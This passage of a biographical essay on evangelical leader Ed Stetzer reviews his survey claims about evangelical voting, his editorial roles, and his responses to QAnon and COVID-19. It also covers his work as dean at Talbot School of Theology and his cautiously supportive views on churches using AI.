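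The table also combines Trump's voters with Hillary Clinton's, so it cannot show what motivated the 81 percent. The Billy Graham Center's *Immigration still motivating evangelical voters* (2018), a release from the same survey, reports that among Trump voters the economy ranked first, at 19 percent, and immigration second, at 15 percent. In the full group, healthcare ranked second.

The claim that many evangelicals backed Trump reluctantly has a similar weakness. About half of evangelicals by belief said they had voted for their candidate. Illinois Baptist adds that 18 percent had voted against Clinton and 15 percent against Trump, and those who voted against Trump are very unlikely to have been his reluctant supporters. Stetzer and MacDonald also cited a Pew poll from June 2016, in which 78 percent of white evangelical voters planned to vote for Trump. Only 30 percent said they would mainly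 be voting for him, while 45 percent said they would mainly be voting against Clinton. This is better evidence because Pew asked the relevant voters about their motives before the election, while LifeWay asked its respondents to recall theirs 18 months afterwards.

Although the article's subtitle presented the survey as debunking the 81 percent, Stetzer and MacDonald disputed only what people inferred from the exit polls, not the polls themselves. The Center's press release, *Evangelicals more issue oriented than candidate focused, new data shows* (2018), reports that 53 percent of evangelicals said they had voted for Trump, compared with 46 percent for Mitt Romney in 2012. The 53 percent and the 81 percent describe different populations. About two-thirds of evangelicals by belief are white, and if 81 percent of those white evangelicals had voted for Trump, they alone would have brought the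 total to 54 percent. The 53 percent may therefore be a share of all evangelicals surveyed, including those who did not vote, though the release does not specify this. White evangelicals by belief may also have supported Trump less than white people who only call themselves evangelical.

Stetzer published some findings that were uncomfortable for evangelicals. Sixty-seven percent of evangelicals agreed that Christians can benefit from a political leader whose personal life does not line up with Christian teaching. The figure in the magazine article is three in four because it counts only people with an opinion. Agreement does not prove that they overlooked character when voting, since a person can benefit from a leader he voted against. More directly, 43 percent of evangelicals thought they should support a leader who made important decisions they liked even when he said or did things they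 disagreed with, compared with 27 percent of non-evangelicals.

Only four in ten evangelicals wanted political advice from their pastor. Stetzer and MacDonald inferred that many were getting it from the culture instead, "and often the most outraged voices". They cited no survey question about where people got their political ideas, but Stetzer expressed the same worry in much of his writing from these years.

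### From columnist to editor-in-chief

Stetzer's main outlet was The Exchange, which began at LifeWay around 2010 as a monthly webcast for pastors. Baptist Press' *Stetzer's 'Exchange' webcast now weekly* (2012) lists discipleship, Bible translations and church planting among the webcast's subjects. His blog of the same name ran on the website of *Christianity Today*, the magazine Graham had founded. The blog covered a wider range of subjects, including surveys, public controversies and Southern Baptist quarrels. In one post, which appears in Sharper Iron's *Ed Stetzer*, he urged the seminary president Paige Patterson to retire.

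The Exchange ended at *Christianity Today* in the last week of June 2021, when Stetzer left for Outreach Inc., a company that sells communications services to churches and publishes for their leaders. In *Headed to Outreach as General Editor*, Stetzer (2021) wrote that he was leaving because he wanted to concentrate on equipping pastors. On July 1 he became editor-in-chief of *Outreach* magazine, which appears every two months, and general editor of the company's websites, including ChurchLeaders.com and Sermon Central. The post was open because James Long, the magazine's longtime editor, had died in April.

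At *Christianity Today* he had been a contributing editor, a title that magazines usually give to regular writers, who have little say over anyone else's articles. An editor-in-chief decides what a publication covers and to what standard, and is responsible for all of it. In *Ed Stetzer to Expand Role With Outreach Inc*, Outreach magazine promised "editorial direction" from Stetzer, which suggests that the staff kept the daily editing. He was still a dean and ran the Center. He had also helped arrange the Center's partnership with the magazine to put on the Amplify conference, so he now had a leading role at both partners.

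He also became a co-host of *BreakPoint This Week*, a half-hour radio program, in 2015. By 2021 he had his own national show, *Ed Stetzer Live*, which aired on Saturdays on Moody Radio and its affiliates. In 2023, Biola said 150 outlets carried it.

### Outrage and conspiracy theories

In 2018 Stetzer published *Christians in the Age of Outrage*, which advises Christians on how to behave amid public anger. He applied this advice most pointedly to Christians who spread conspiracy theories. Fathom Mag quotes him as arguing that they break the biblical commandment against bearing false witness.

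In September 2020 he wrote in USA Today that evangelicals needed to confront QAnon, whose followers believed that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child traffickers. Readers told him that QAnon was not a real problem in churches. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, during which some rioters prayed aloud in the Senate chamber, he called for a reckoning. "How were we so easily fooled by conspiracy theories?" he asked on NPR (Ross, 2021, *Christians and the conspiracy theories that helped fuel the Capitol mob*).

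Stetzer answered his own question later that year at a webinar, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Disinformation and Faith Communities*. Conspiracy theories, he said, "run on the tracks that religion has already laid". Evangelicals believe in a hidden battle between good and evil and expect God to reveal everything one day. They are used to looking for signs of God at work, much as QAnon's followers looked for clues. QAnon promised a "Great Awakening", the name historians give to two early American revivals. Many evangelicals also distrusted the press before QAnon existed, and social media, which rewards whatever makes people angry, brought the believers together.

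The evidence for that distrust is fairly good. In the Center's 2018 poll, according to Word&Way's *QAnon*, 52 percent of evangelicals by belief strongly agreed that the mainstream media produced fake news. The evidence on conspiracy theories is thinner. Stetzer cited a survey in which half of Protestant pastors said they heard such theories in their churches, and about one in eight strongly agreed that members were sharing them. A pastor who had heard the theories from a single member could truthfully say yes, so the survey doesn't show how many churchgoers believed them. The overlap with evangelical ideas may explain why QAnon appealed to some American churchgoers, but Stetzer pointed out that it also had a substantial following in France without the same tie to religion, so people evidently did not need those ideas to believe it.

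### Churches and COVID-19

The Center launched a website for churches, coronavirusandthechurch.com, on March 12, 2020, the day after President Trump addressed the nation about the pandemic. Religion News Service's *New website offers resources for churches responding to coronavirus* (2020) lists the site's partners as Wheaton's Humanitarian Disaster Institute and Saddleback Church in California, led by Rick Warren. The site offered a 28-page planning manual, help with streaming services and information from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Stetzer advised that churches might have to stop meeting temporarily to protect vulnerable people. He also devoted The Exchange to pandemic advice and started a podcast, on which he interviewed Francis Collins in January 2021. Collins, an evangelical geneticist, directed the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research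 agency.

Stetzer interviewed him again that September, this time for ChurchLeaders. Stetzer said he advised pastors who were uneasy about preaching on vaccines to post a picture of their own vaccination instead. In early 2022 the conservative writer Megan Basham opened her Daily Wire opinion piece, *How The Federal Government Used Evangelical Leaders To Spread Covid Propaganda*, with this interview. The piece also criticized Warren, the pastor Tim Keller and others. Basham argued that Stetzer had used his standing among pastors to help the government and had never asked why pastors should be involved in its health messaging.

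Basham's best point concerns masks. Mouser quotes Collins in *NIH Director Dr. Francis Collins on COVID, Vaccines* as saying that without masks in schools "it's guaranteed we're going to have outbreaks". Experts disagreed about how much masks helped young children, so an interviewer should have asked how Collins could be so sure. By Basham's account, Stetzer simply agreed. He was also general editor of the site that carried the interview, so he was partly responsible for the standard of questioning.

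The criticism is weaker on vaccines, which greatly reduced the risk of dying from COVID-19. Stetzer's audience also particularly needed the message. The Roys Report, a Christian news site, cites a Pew poll from August 2021 in which about two-thirds of white evangelicals had received at least one dose, compared with almost three-quarters of all Americans.

Basham also accused Stetzer of dismissing the possibility that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Her evidence was a deleted essay from April 2020 in which he mocked the belief that "some secret lab created this as a biological weapon" and that everyone was covering it up. The line she quoted does not mention an accidental leak, which is a different and much more plausible idea. She inferred that he was following Collins because Collins had spoken on the subject two days earlier. But Stetzer had already been writing about conspiracy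 theories for several years, as GetReligion noted. Basham conceded that he could not have known about the private emails that later led critics to accuse Collins of suppressing debate.

She wrote, at least partly in error, that Stetzer ended the podcast by announcing a formal partnership with the Biden administration, which would launch coronavirusandthechurch.com. The site was already 18 months old and had launched during Trump's presidency. Stetzer may have announced some new cooperation on it, and the episode's notes on ChurchLeaders did refer listeners to the NIH and to We Can Do This, the government's vaccination campaign.

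Evangelicals were divided over Basham's article. Taunton (2022), in *Preachers Gone Wild*, called it a "devastating indictment", and a columnist at The American Conservative who supported vaccination found it disturbing. A doctor quoted in The Roys Report replied that doctors and nurses in churches across the country were giving the same advice as Collins. The commentator Erick Erickson was troubled by the article at first but later called for an end to the infighting. A later Daily Wire article, *How Church Leaders Aligned With Fauci To Discredit Experts*, named Stetzer again. Its main evidence was a 2020 statement promoting masks and vaccines, but the article did not list him among the signers.

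Basham reported that Stetzer did not respond when the Daily Wire asked whether he had changed his view of Collins. In The Christian Post's *5 controversies surrounding former NIH Director Francis Collins*, the podcaster Josh Daws treated the silence of Collins's evangelical admirers as damning in itself. Stetzer's silence does not prove anything about his motives, but he was the person best placed to explain what he and the government had agreed and why he had deleted the essay.

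## Talbot School of Theology and his statements on artificial intelligence, since 2023

Talbot School of Theology, founded in 1952, is a nondenominational school within Biola University in La Mirada, near Los Angeles. Religion News Service's *Phoenix Seminary to be acquired by Biola University* (2026) describes Biola as conservative, evangelical and committed to scriptural inerrancy, the belief that the Bible contains no errors. Talbot runs a seminary for graduate students and teaches Biola's undergraduates, who all take 30 credits of biblical and theological studies. Stetzer estimated that Talbot's faculty was six or seven times the size of the one he had led at Wheaton.

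Stetzer became dean of Talbot in July 2023, succeeding Clint Arnold, who had stepped down to return to teaching. A committee of faculty, staff and alumni helped with the national search, and Biola University announced Stetzer's appointment on February 22, 2023. In the announcement, Biola's president, Barry Corey, stressed that Stetzer's convictions matched the university's. The provost, Matthew Hall, praised his ability to connect "the academy and the church" and to widen access to theological education.

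Stetzer later wrote in Biola University's *Monday Talbot Update* that Talbot's enrollment had been slowly declining and that Biola had hired him, according to his account of the announcement, to reverse the decline. The announcement contains praise for enrollment growth at Wheaton but no mention of a decline at Talbot. Still, Stetzer had publicly acknowledged the decline in his first months as dean, so whether enrollment recovers is a fair test of his work there.

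### Why churches doubt seminaries

Shortly before he started, Stetzer appeared on Talbot's podcast, Think Biblically, in the episode *Do Christian Universities Still Matter*. He said that many churches valued theological education less than they had 30 to 50 years earlier, but he said little about why. He gave more detail that fall in Talbot Magazine's *Ministry Preparation in a Shifting Culture*. A pastor with a seminary degree and a Cambridge doctorate had told him that seminary had not covered most of what people in his church now asked about. Stetzer attributed this partly to the speed of cultural change, and gave gender identity as an example of a subject that had not been "on the radar" ten years before.

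Sean McDowell, a Talbot professor who co-hosts the podcast, pointed out that seminaries also compete with free lectures and debates online. Stetzer replied that a prescribed course makes students read what they would not choose for themselves. When he was a new pastor in Buffalo, he had taken only two religion courses. He was keen on Reformed theology, the tradition that goes back to John Calvin, but might not have chosen to read much about the Holy Spirit or the defense of Christian belief.

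That is a good argument for studying broadly, but it does not address the case of the pastor with the Cambridge doctorate, who had completed a prescribed course and still found himself unprepared.

Stetzer's plans were mainly about access. He told Think Biblically that parts of theological education were in "a race to the bottom" to make degrees as short and easy as possible. He preferred the approach he had used at Wheaton, where he recruited groups of students through partners such as the church planting network Acts 29 and Propel, which sent more than 100 women. Students might come to campus only three times a year, but they did all the reading and writing. By his account, the program had about 400 students, and the hours they studied had doubled in two years.

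Stetzer told Talbot Magazine that Talbot needed no "substantive cultural or even academic change". He wanted to make the school better known, recruit more students and offer some classes in other cities, which students would combine with online study and visits to campus.

### What has changed at Talbot

Biola merged its Cook School of Intercultural Studies into Talbot in 2024, which gave mission work a larger place in the curriculum. The 2025 report from the Association of Theological Schools, the accrediting body, counted 753 full-time equivalent students at Talbot, with every 12 master's credit hours or six doctoral credit hours equal to one student. According to Biola University's *Talbot School of Theology Is One of Top Three Largest Multi-Denominational Seminaries*, only Dallas, with 1,361, and Asbury, with 888, were larger among seminaries not tied to one denomination. Stetzer had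 ranked Talbot fifth when he arrived.

By the fall of 2025, Talbot had more than 1,500 seminary students, counting part-time and full-time students equally. Stetzer reported that this headcount had grown 11 percent in two years and that the number of undergraduates majoring in Bible, theology and ministry had grown 29 percent. He excluded students who came with the Cook School from the 11 percent figure, though including them would have raised it.

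In Logos' *3 Pivotal Trends in Theological Education*, Stetzer wrote that American seminary enrollment had risen about 13 percent in a decade, or little more than 1 percent a year. Talbot's growth of 11 percent in two years, or more than 5 percent a year, is well above that. The latest annual figures also showed full-time equivalent enrollment up 8.6 percent and headcount up 5.3 percent, so the average student was taking more classes. It is hard to tell how much of this is Stetzer's doing, because he wrote that the turnaround "was starting just before I came" and did not publish the earlier figures that would show how fast.

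Stetzer credits Talbot's growth to publicity and doctrine in particular. He has toured the country speaking to pastors, and he requires prospective professors to believe Talbot's doctrinal statement, not merely agree to "work within" it. "Schools drift one hire at a time," he wrote. In Logos he argued more generally that growth had a "clear correlation" with a high view of the Bible's authority.

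Three schools that Stetzer named as having led the way for evangelicals complicate his conclusion. Over the decade, full-time equivalent enrollment fell 28 percent at Gordon-Conwell and 57 percent at Fuller, and Trinity Evangelical Divinity School sold its Illinois campus and joined a Canadian university. Stetzer based his conclusion largely on a list of the ten largest seminaries, which leaves out conservative schools that stayed small or shrank.

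One of those smaller schools, Phoenix Seminary in Scottsdale, Arizona, is now part of Talbot. It shared Talbot's commitment to inerrancy, and in January 2026 its board offered to donate the seminary's assets to Biola. Board chairman Ron Ogan said that the school was not in crisis but had seen the market shrinking and wanted to act while it was financially secure. MinistryWatch's *Biola University Acquires Phoenix Seminary* puts the combined enrollment at about 1,800, which suggests that Phoenix brought roughly 300 students. The acquisition moved Talbot into second place among nondenominational seminaries, behind Dallas.

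Stetzer has also carried out his plan for classes in other cities. According to Biola University, Talbot used a $10 million Lilly grant to create Talbot Embedded, which combines local classes with online study. In an August 2026 Biola University post, *Welcome to a New Academic Year at Talbot School of Theology*, Stetzer wrote that the program had started in San Diego and Seattle and that Las Vegas and Honolulu should follow. He also welcomed the first students at Talbot Seminary Phoenix.

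Stetzer is still dean of Talbot, according to *NW Valley*, Biola University's page for a church leaders' meeting on November 12, 2026. He is also a teaching pastor at Mariners Church in Orange County. Wycliffe Hall's *Dr Ed Stetzer* lists him as a visiting scholar who teaches at the Oxford college twice a year.

### Artificial intelligence: the case for building

Since 2024 Stetzer has often spoken and written about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT. These run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. His radio show on September 14, 2024, was about how churches could use AI and help their members understand it. Moody Radio's *Preparing Your Church for AI* (2024) lists as guests Michael Arena, dean of Biola's business school, and Steele Billings, who ran the AI business of Gloo, a Colorado company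 that sells technology to churches.

In June 2023, Gloo announced an investment in Outreach, which publishes the magazine Stetzer edits (Gloo, 2023). According to its own description of its business, Gloo acquired Outreach in its 2024 fiscal year. Stetzer had become the magazine's editor in 2021, before Gloo announced its investment.

In 2025 he wrote the foreword to *AI Goes to Church* by Todd Korpi, a pastor and missiologist. Korpi (2025) argues that people are adopting AI much faster than they are thinking about it, and that Christians should help lead the discussion. Korpi and Stetzer also work together in the Digital Mission Consortia, a group of ministries and schools, including Talbot, that studies how to do Christian ministry online. Korpi led its research, and Stetzer is a co-convener.

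That October, Stetzer spoke at a Gloo hackathon in Boulder, Colorado, an event where teams compete to build software quickly. Nearly 700 people competed for $250,000 in prizes. He said Christians could not simply criticize what technology companies made. "We need to produce some things that actually evidence a better way," he said in ChurchLeaders' *Ed Stetzer Challenges Believers To Think and Act 'Christianly'*. He was glad Christians were moving faster than they had with the World Wide Web, which he said took them 20 years to accept.

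That history is too simple, since Korpi dates the first online worship service to 1986, before the Web existed. He thinks that mission agencies and church planting networks usually adopt new technology early, while local congregations lag. If he is right, a hall full of Christian programmers is weak evidence that ordinary churches will use what they build.

Stetzer's main practical argument is that AI could let small churches "look and function like large churches" by automating their processes, as he told Mouser, who wrote the ChurchLeaders article. Small churches usually cannot pay someone to edit video and run social media, as large churches can. His example was Sermon Shots, which he said he works with. The software turns a recorded sermon into short videos and other material.

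The savings are plausible, but he gave no figures for them, and large churches can buy the same software. Small churches won't necessarily be the first to benefit. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that a survey by Stetzer's former department at Lifeway found widespread skepticism about AI's reliability.

Stetzer expects even more from AI in missions, because it can translate between languages and reach places where missionaries cannot go. He compared it to shortwave radio, which carried Christian broadcasts around the world. He also said he was about to launch a master's degree and a doctorate in digital mission. He told the hackathon that it would be "naive at best, reckless at worst" not to expect technological failures that would significantly harm people.

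One danger is that believers will accept whatever a chatbot tells them. Stetzer told Mouser that people growing in faith need critical thinking, because they cannot have everything "regurgitated without understanding the background". His case for a seminary education is similar, because students there also learn where an answer comes from.

### Loneliness and embodied community

Stetzer set out his views at greater length in a series of undated articles for Gloo's website. In *Flourishing in the Age of AI*, he argues that panic about AI overlooks the good uses Christians have made of earlier inventions such as the printing press, and that passivity leaves the technology to developers who tend to put profit first. He asks what AI is "doing to us" as well as what it can do, and judges a tool by whether it helps people flourish, by which he means living in right relationship with God, each other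 and the world.

Stetzer worries most that people will use chatbots in place of one another. *Why AI Can Never Replace Real Community* begins with the biblical teaching that God made humans in his own image, and contrasts this with AI, which humans made in theirs. AI can imitate empathy, but it has no body and cannot forgive, make sacrifices or be physically present. Stetzer thinks people need relationships that include forgiveness, sacrifice and physical presence, and that more convincing chatbots will make it easier to mistake an imitation for a real relationship.

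He was more alarmed in ChurchTechToday's *Addressing Loneliness*, a podcast apparently recorded in spring 2026. He said that many young men were already isolated and looking online for meaning, and that a chatbot would now learn about them and always agree with them, whereas real relationships involve friction. He predicted "a mental health crisis unlike anything we've seen".

The theology explains why a Christian would regard a chatbot as a poor companion, but the prediction about what will happen to people's minds needs evidence. The host cited a Pew finding that 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots, but this does not measure how chatbots affect them. If chatbot users turn out to be lonelier than other people, the reason could be that lonely people seek out chatbots.

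Stetzer's remedy is the small group, in which church members meet regularly to study and support each other. He said that in surveys of about 8,000 people by Lifeway and the research firm Barna, those in small groups scored higher on every measure of health. As with mentoring in his NAMB studies, the groups may not explain the whole difference, since healthy, sociable people are probably more likely to join one.

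In *Discerning Together in the Age of Technology*, Stetzer and Korpi also want church members to discuss AI together, since a retired teacher may notice something a young software developer misses. *How Church Leaders Can Lead Faithfully in the Age of AI* gives pastors much the same advice and encourages them to use AI for administration and research so they have more time for people.

### Jobs, weapons and human control

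Stetzer says little about job loss. In *Flourishing in the Age of AI* he notes that forecasts range from universal abundance to catastrophic poverty, but he doesn't pursue the question because Christians "have never measured technology primarily by productivity". Yet he counts people's vocations as part of flourishing, so by his own standard the loss of work deserves more than a paragraph. On the 2026 podcast he did say that AI and economic change would further disrupt young men's path to a middle-class life.

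Corey Alderin, the chief executive of Sermon Shots, said on the podcast that he wants a person to check AI's output before a church publishes it. Stetzer compared this to AI companies' break with the Pentagon over keeping a person in the decision. He had recently visited Ukraine, and he feared what Russia, Iran and China would do with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human approval. He wanted "a person in the system" at all times, though he named no law or treaty that would require it. None of the four Gloo articles discusses government regulation of AI.

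He also expected AI itself to be dangerous, because it is made in the image of sinful people. "Of course AI is going to try to kill somebody," he said, referring to a case study he did not name. Language models do pick up human faults from human writing, but a system can also do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, even if it has not learned malice from people. Stetzer underrated the technology when he said it was still just "regurgitating" what people had already said, since models can also work out answers that nobody has written down.

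### His ties to the companies, and a Christian objection

Stetzer has been open about working with companies whose products he discusses. On the podcast he said he was "on the sermon shots team", and near the end of *Discerning Together in the Age of Technology* he explains "why I work with Gloo". He doesn't say in either place whether the company pays him. His clearest formal link to Gloo is his editorship at Outreach, which Gloo owns. ChurchLeaders disclosed that ownership below his hackathon interview. Jessica Mouser, who wrote the article, also produces his podcast.

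Stetzer endorses using AI to rework sermons that pastors have already preached, which is among the uses he supports and is the service Sermon Shots sells. He would be more persuasive on that subject if he cited results from churches with no connection to the company. His ties do not make his arguments wrong, and his warnings about loneliness do little to promote AI.

Many church leaders already agree with Stetzer about using AI. The Washington Stand's *Are American Churches Becoming Pastored by AI?* (2025) cites an Exponential survey in which 91 percent of ministry leaders favored using it in ministry and 61 percent used it at least weekly, up from 25 percent a year earlier. But people who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it, and Lifeway found more mixed opinions among pastors and churchgoers.

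A 2026 essay in Christianity Today is much more pessimistic, arguing that "digital gnosticism" has shaped AI's design. The ancient Gnostics saw the material world as a prison to escape through secret knowledge. According to the essay, their digital successors treat bodily limits and the ordinary frictions of community as problems for technology to remove. The essay is about AI in general, but its argument could extend to preaching. A pastor who used AI to avoid the slow work of preparing a sermon would be adopting the same attitude, even if everything in the sermon were true.

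Stetzer could accept much of this, since he also thinks that AI reflects its makers and that people need bodies and friction. He would probably reply that a tool's origins do not determine how Christians may use it, and that a pastor can stay in charge of the words. On the podcast he said he would let AI summarize a sermon as a blog post only if he read the result and it kept to his own words. Asked later how he used AI every day, he joked that it wrote his sermons. During the recording, he received an email from a professor interested in teaching at Talbot. The email still contained the chatbot's instruction to "briefly mention any relevant experience or qualifications".

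Reading the output would have caught that mistake, but it would not show whether a pastor who hands more of the work to AI each year is gradually losing the ability to do it. Stetzer has this kind of harm in mind when he asks what AI is doing to us.
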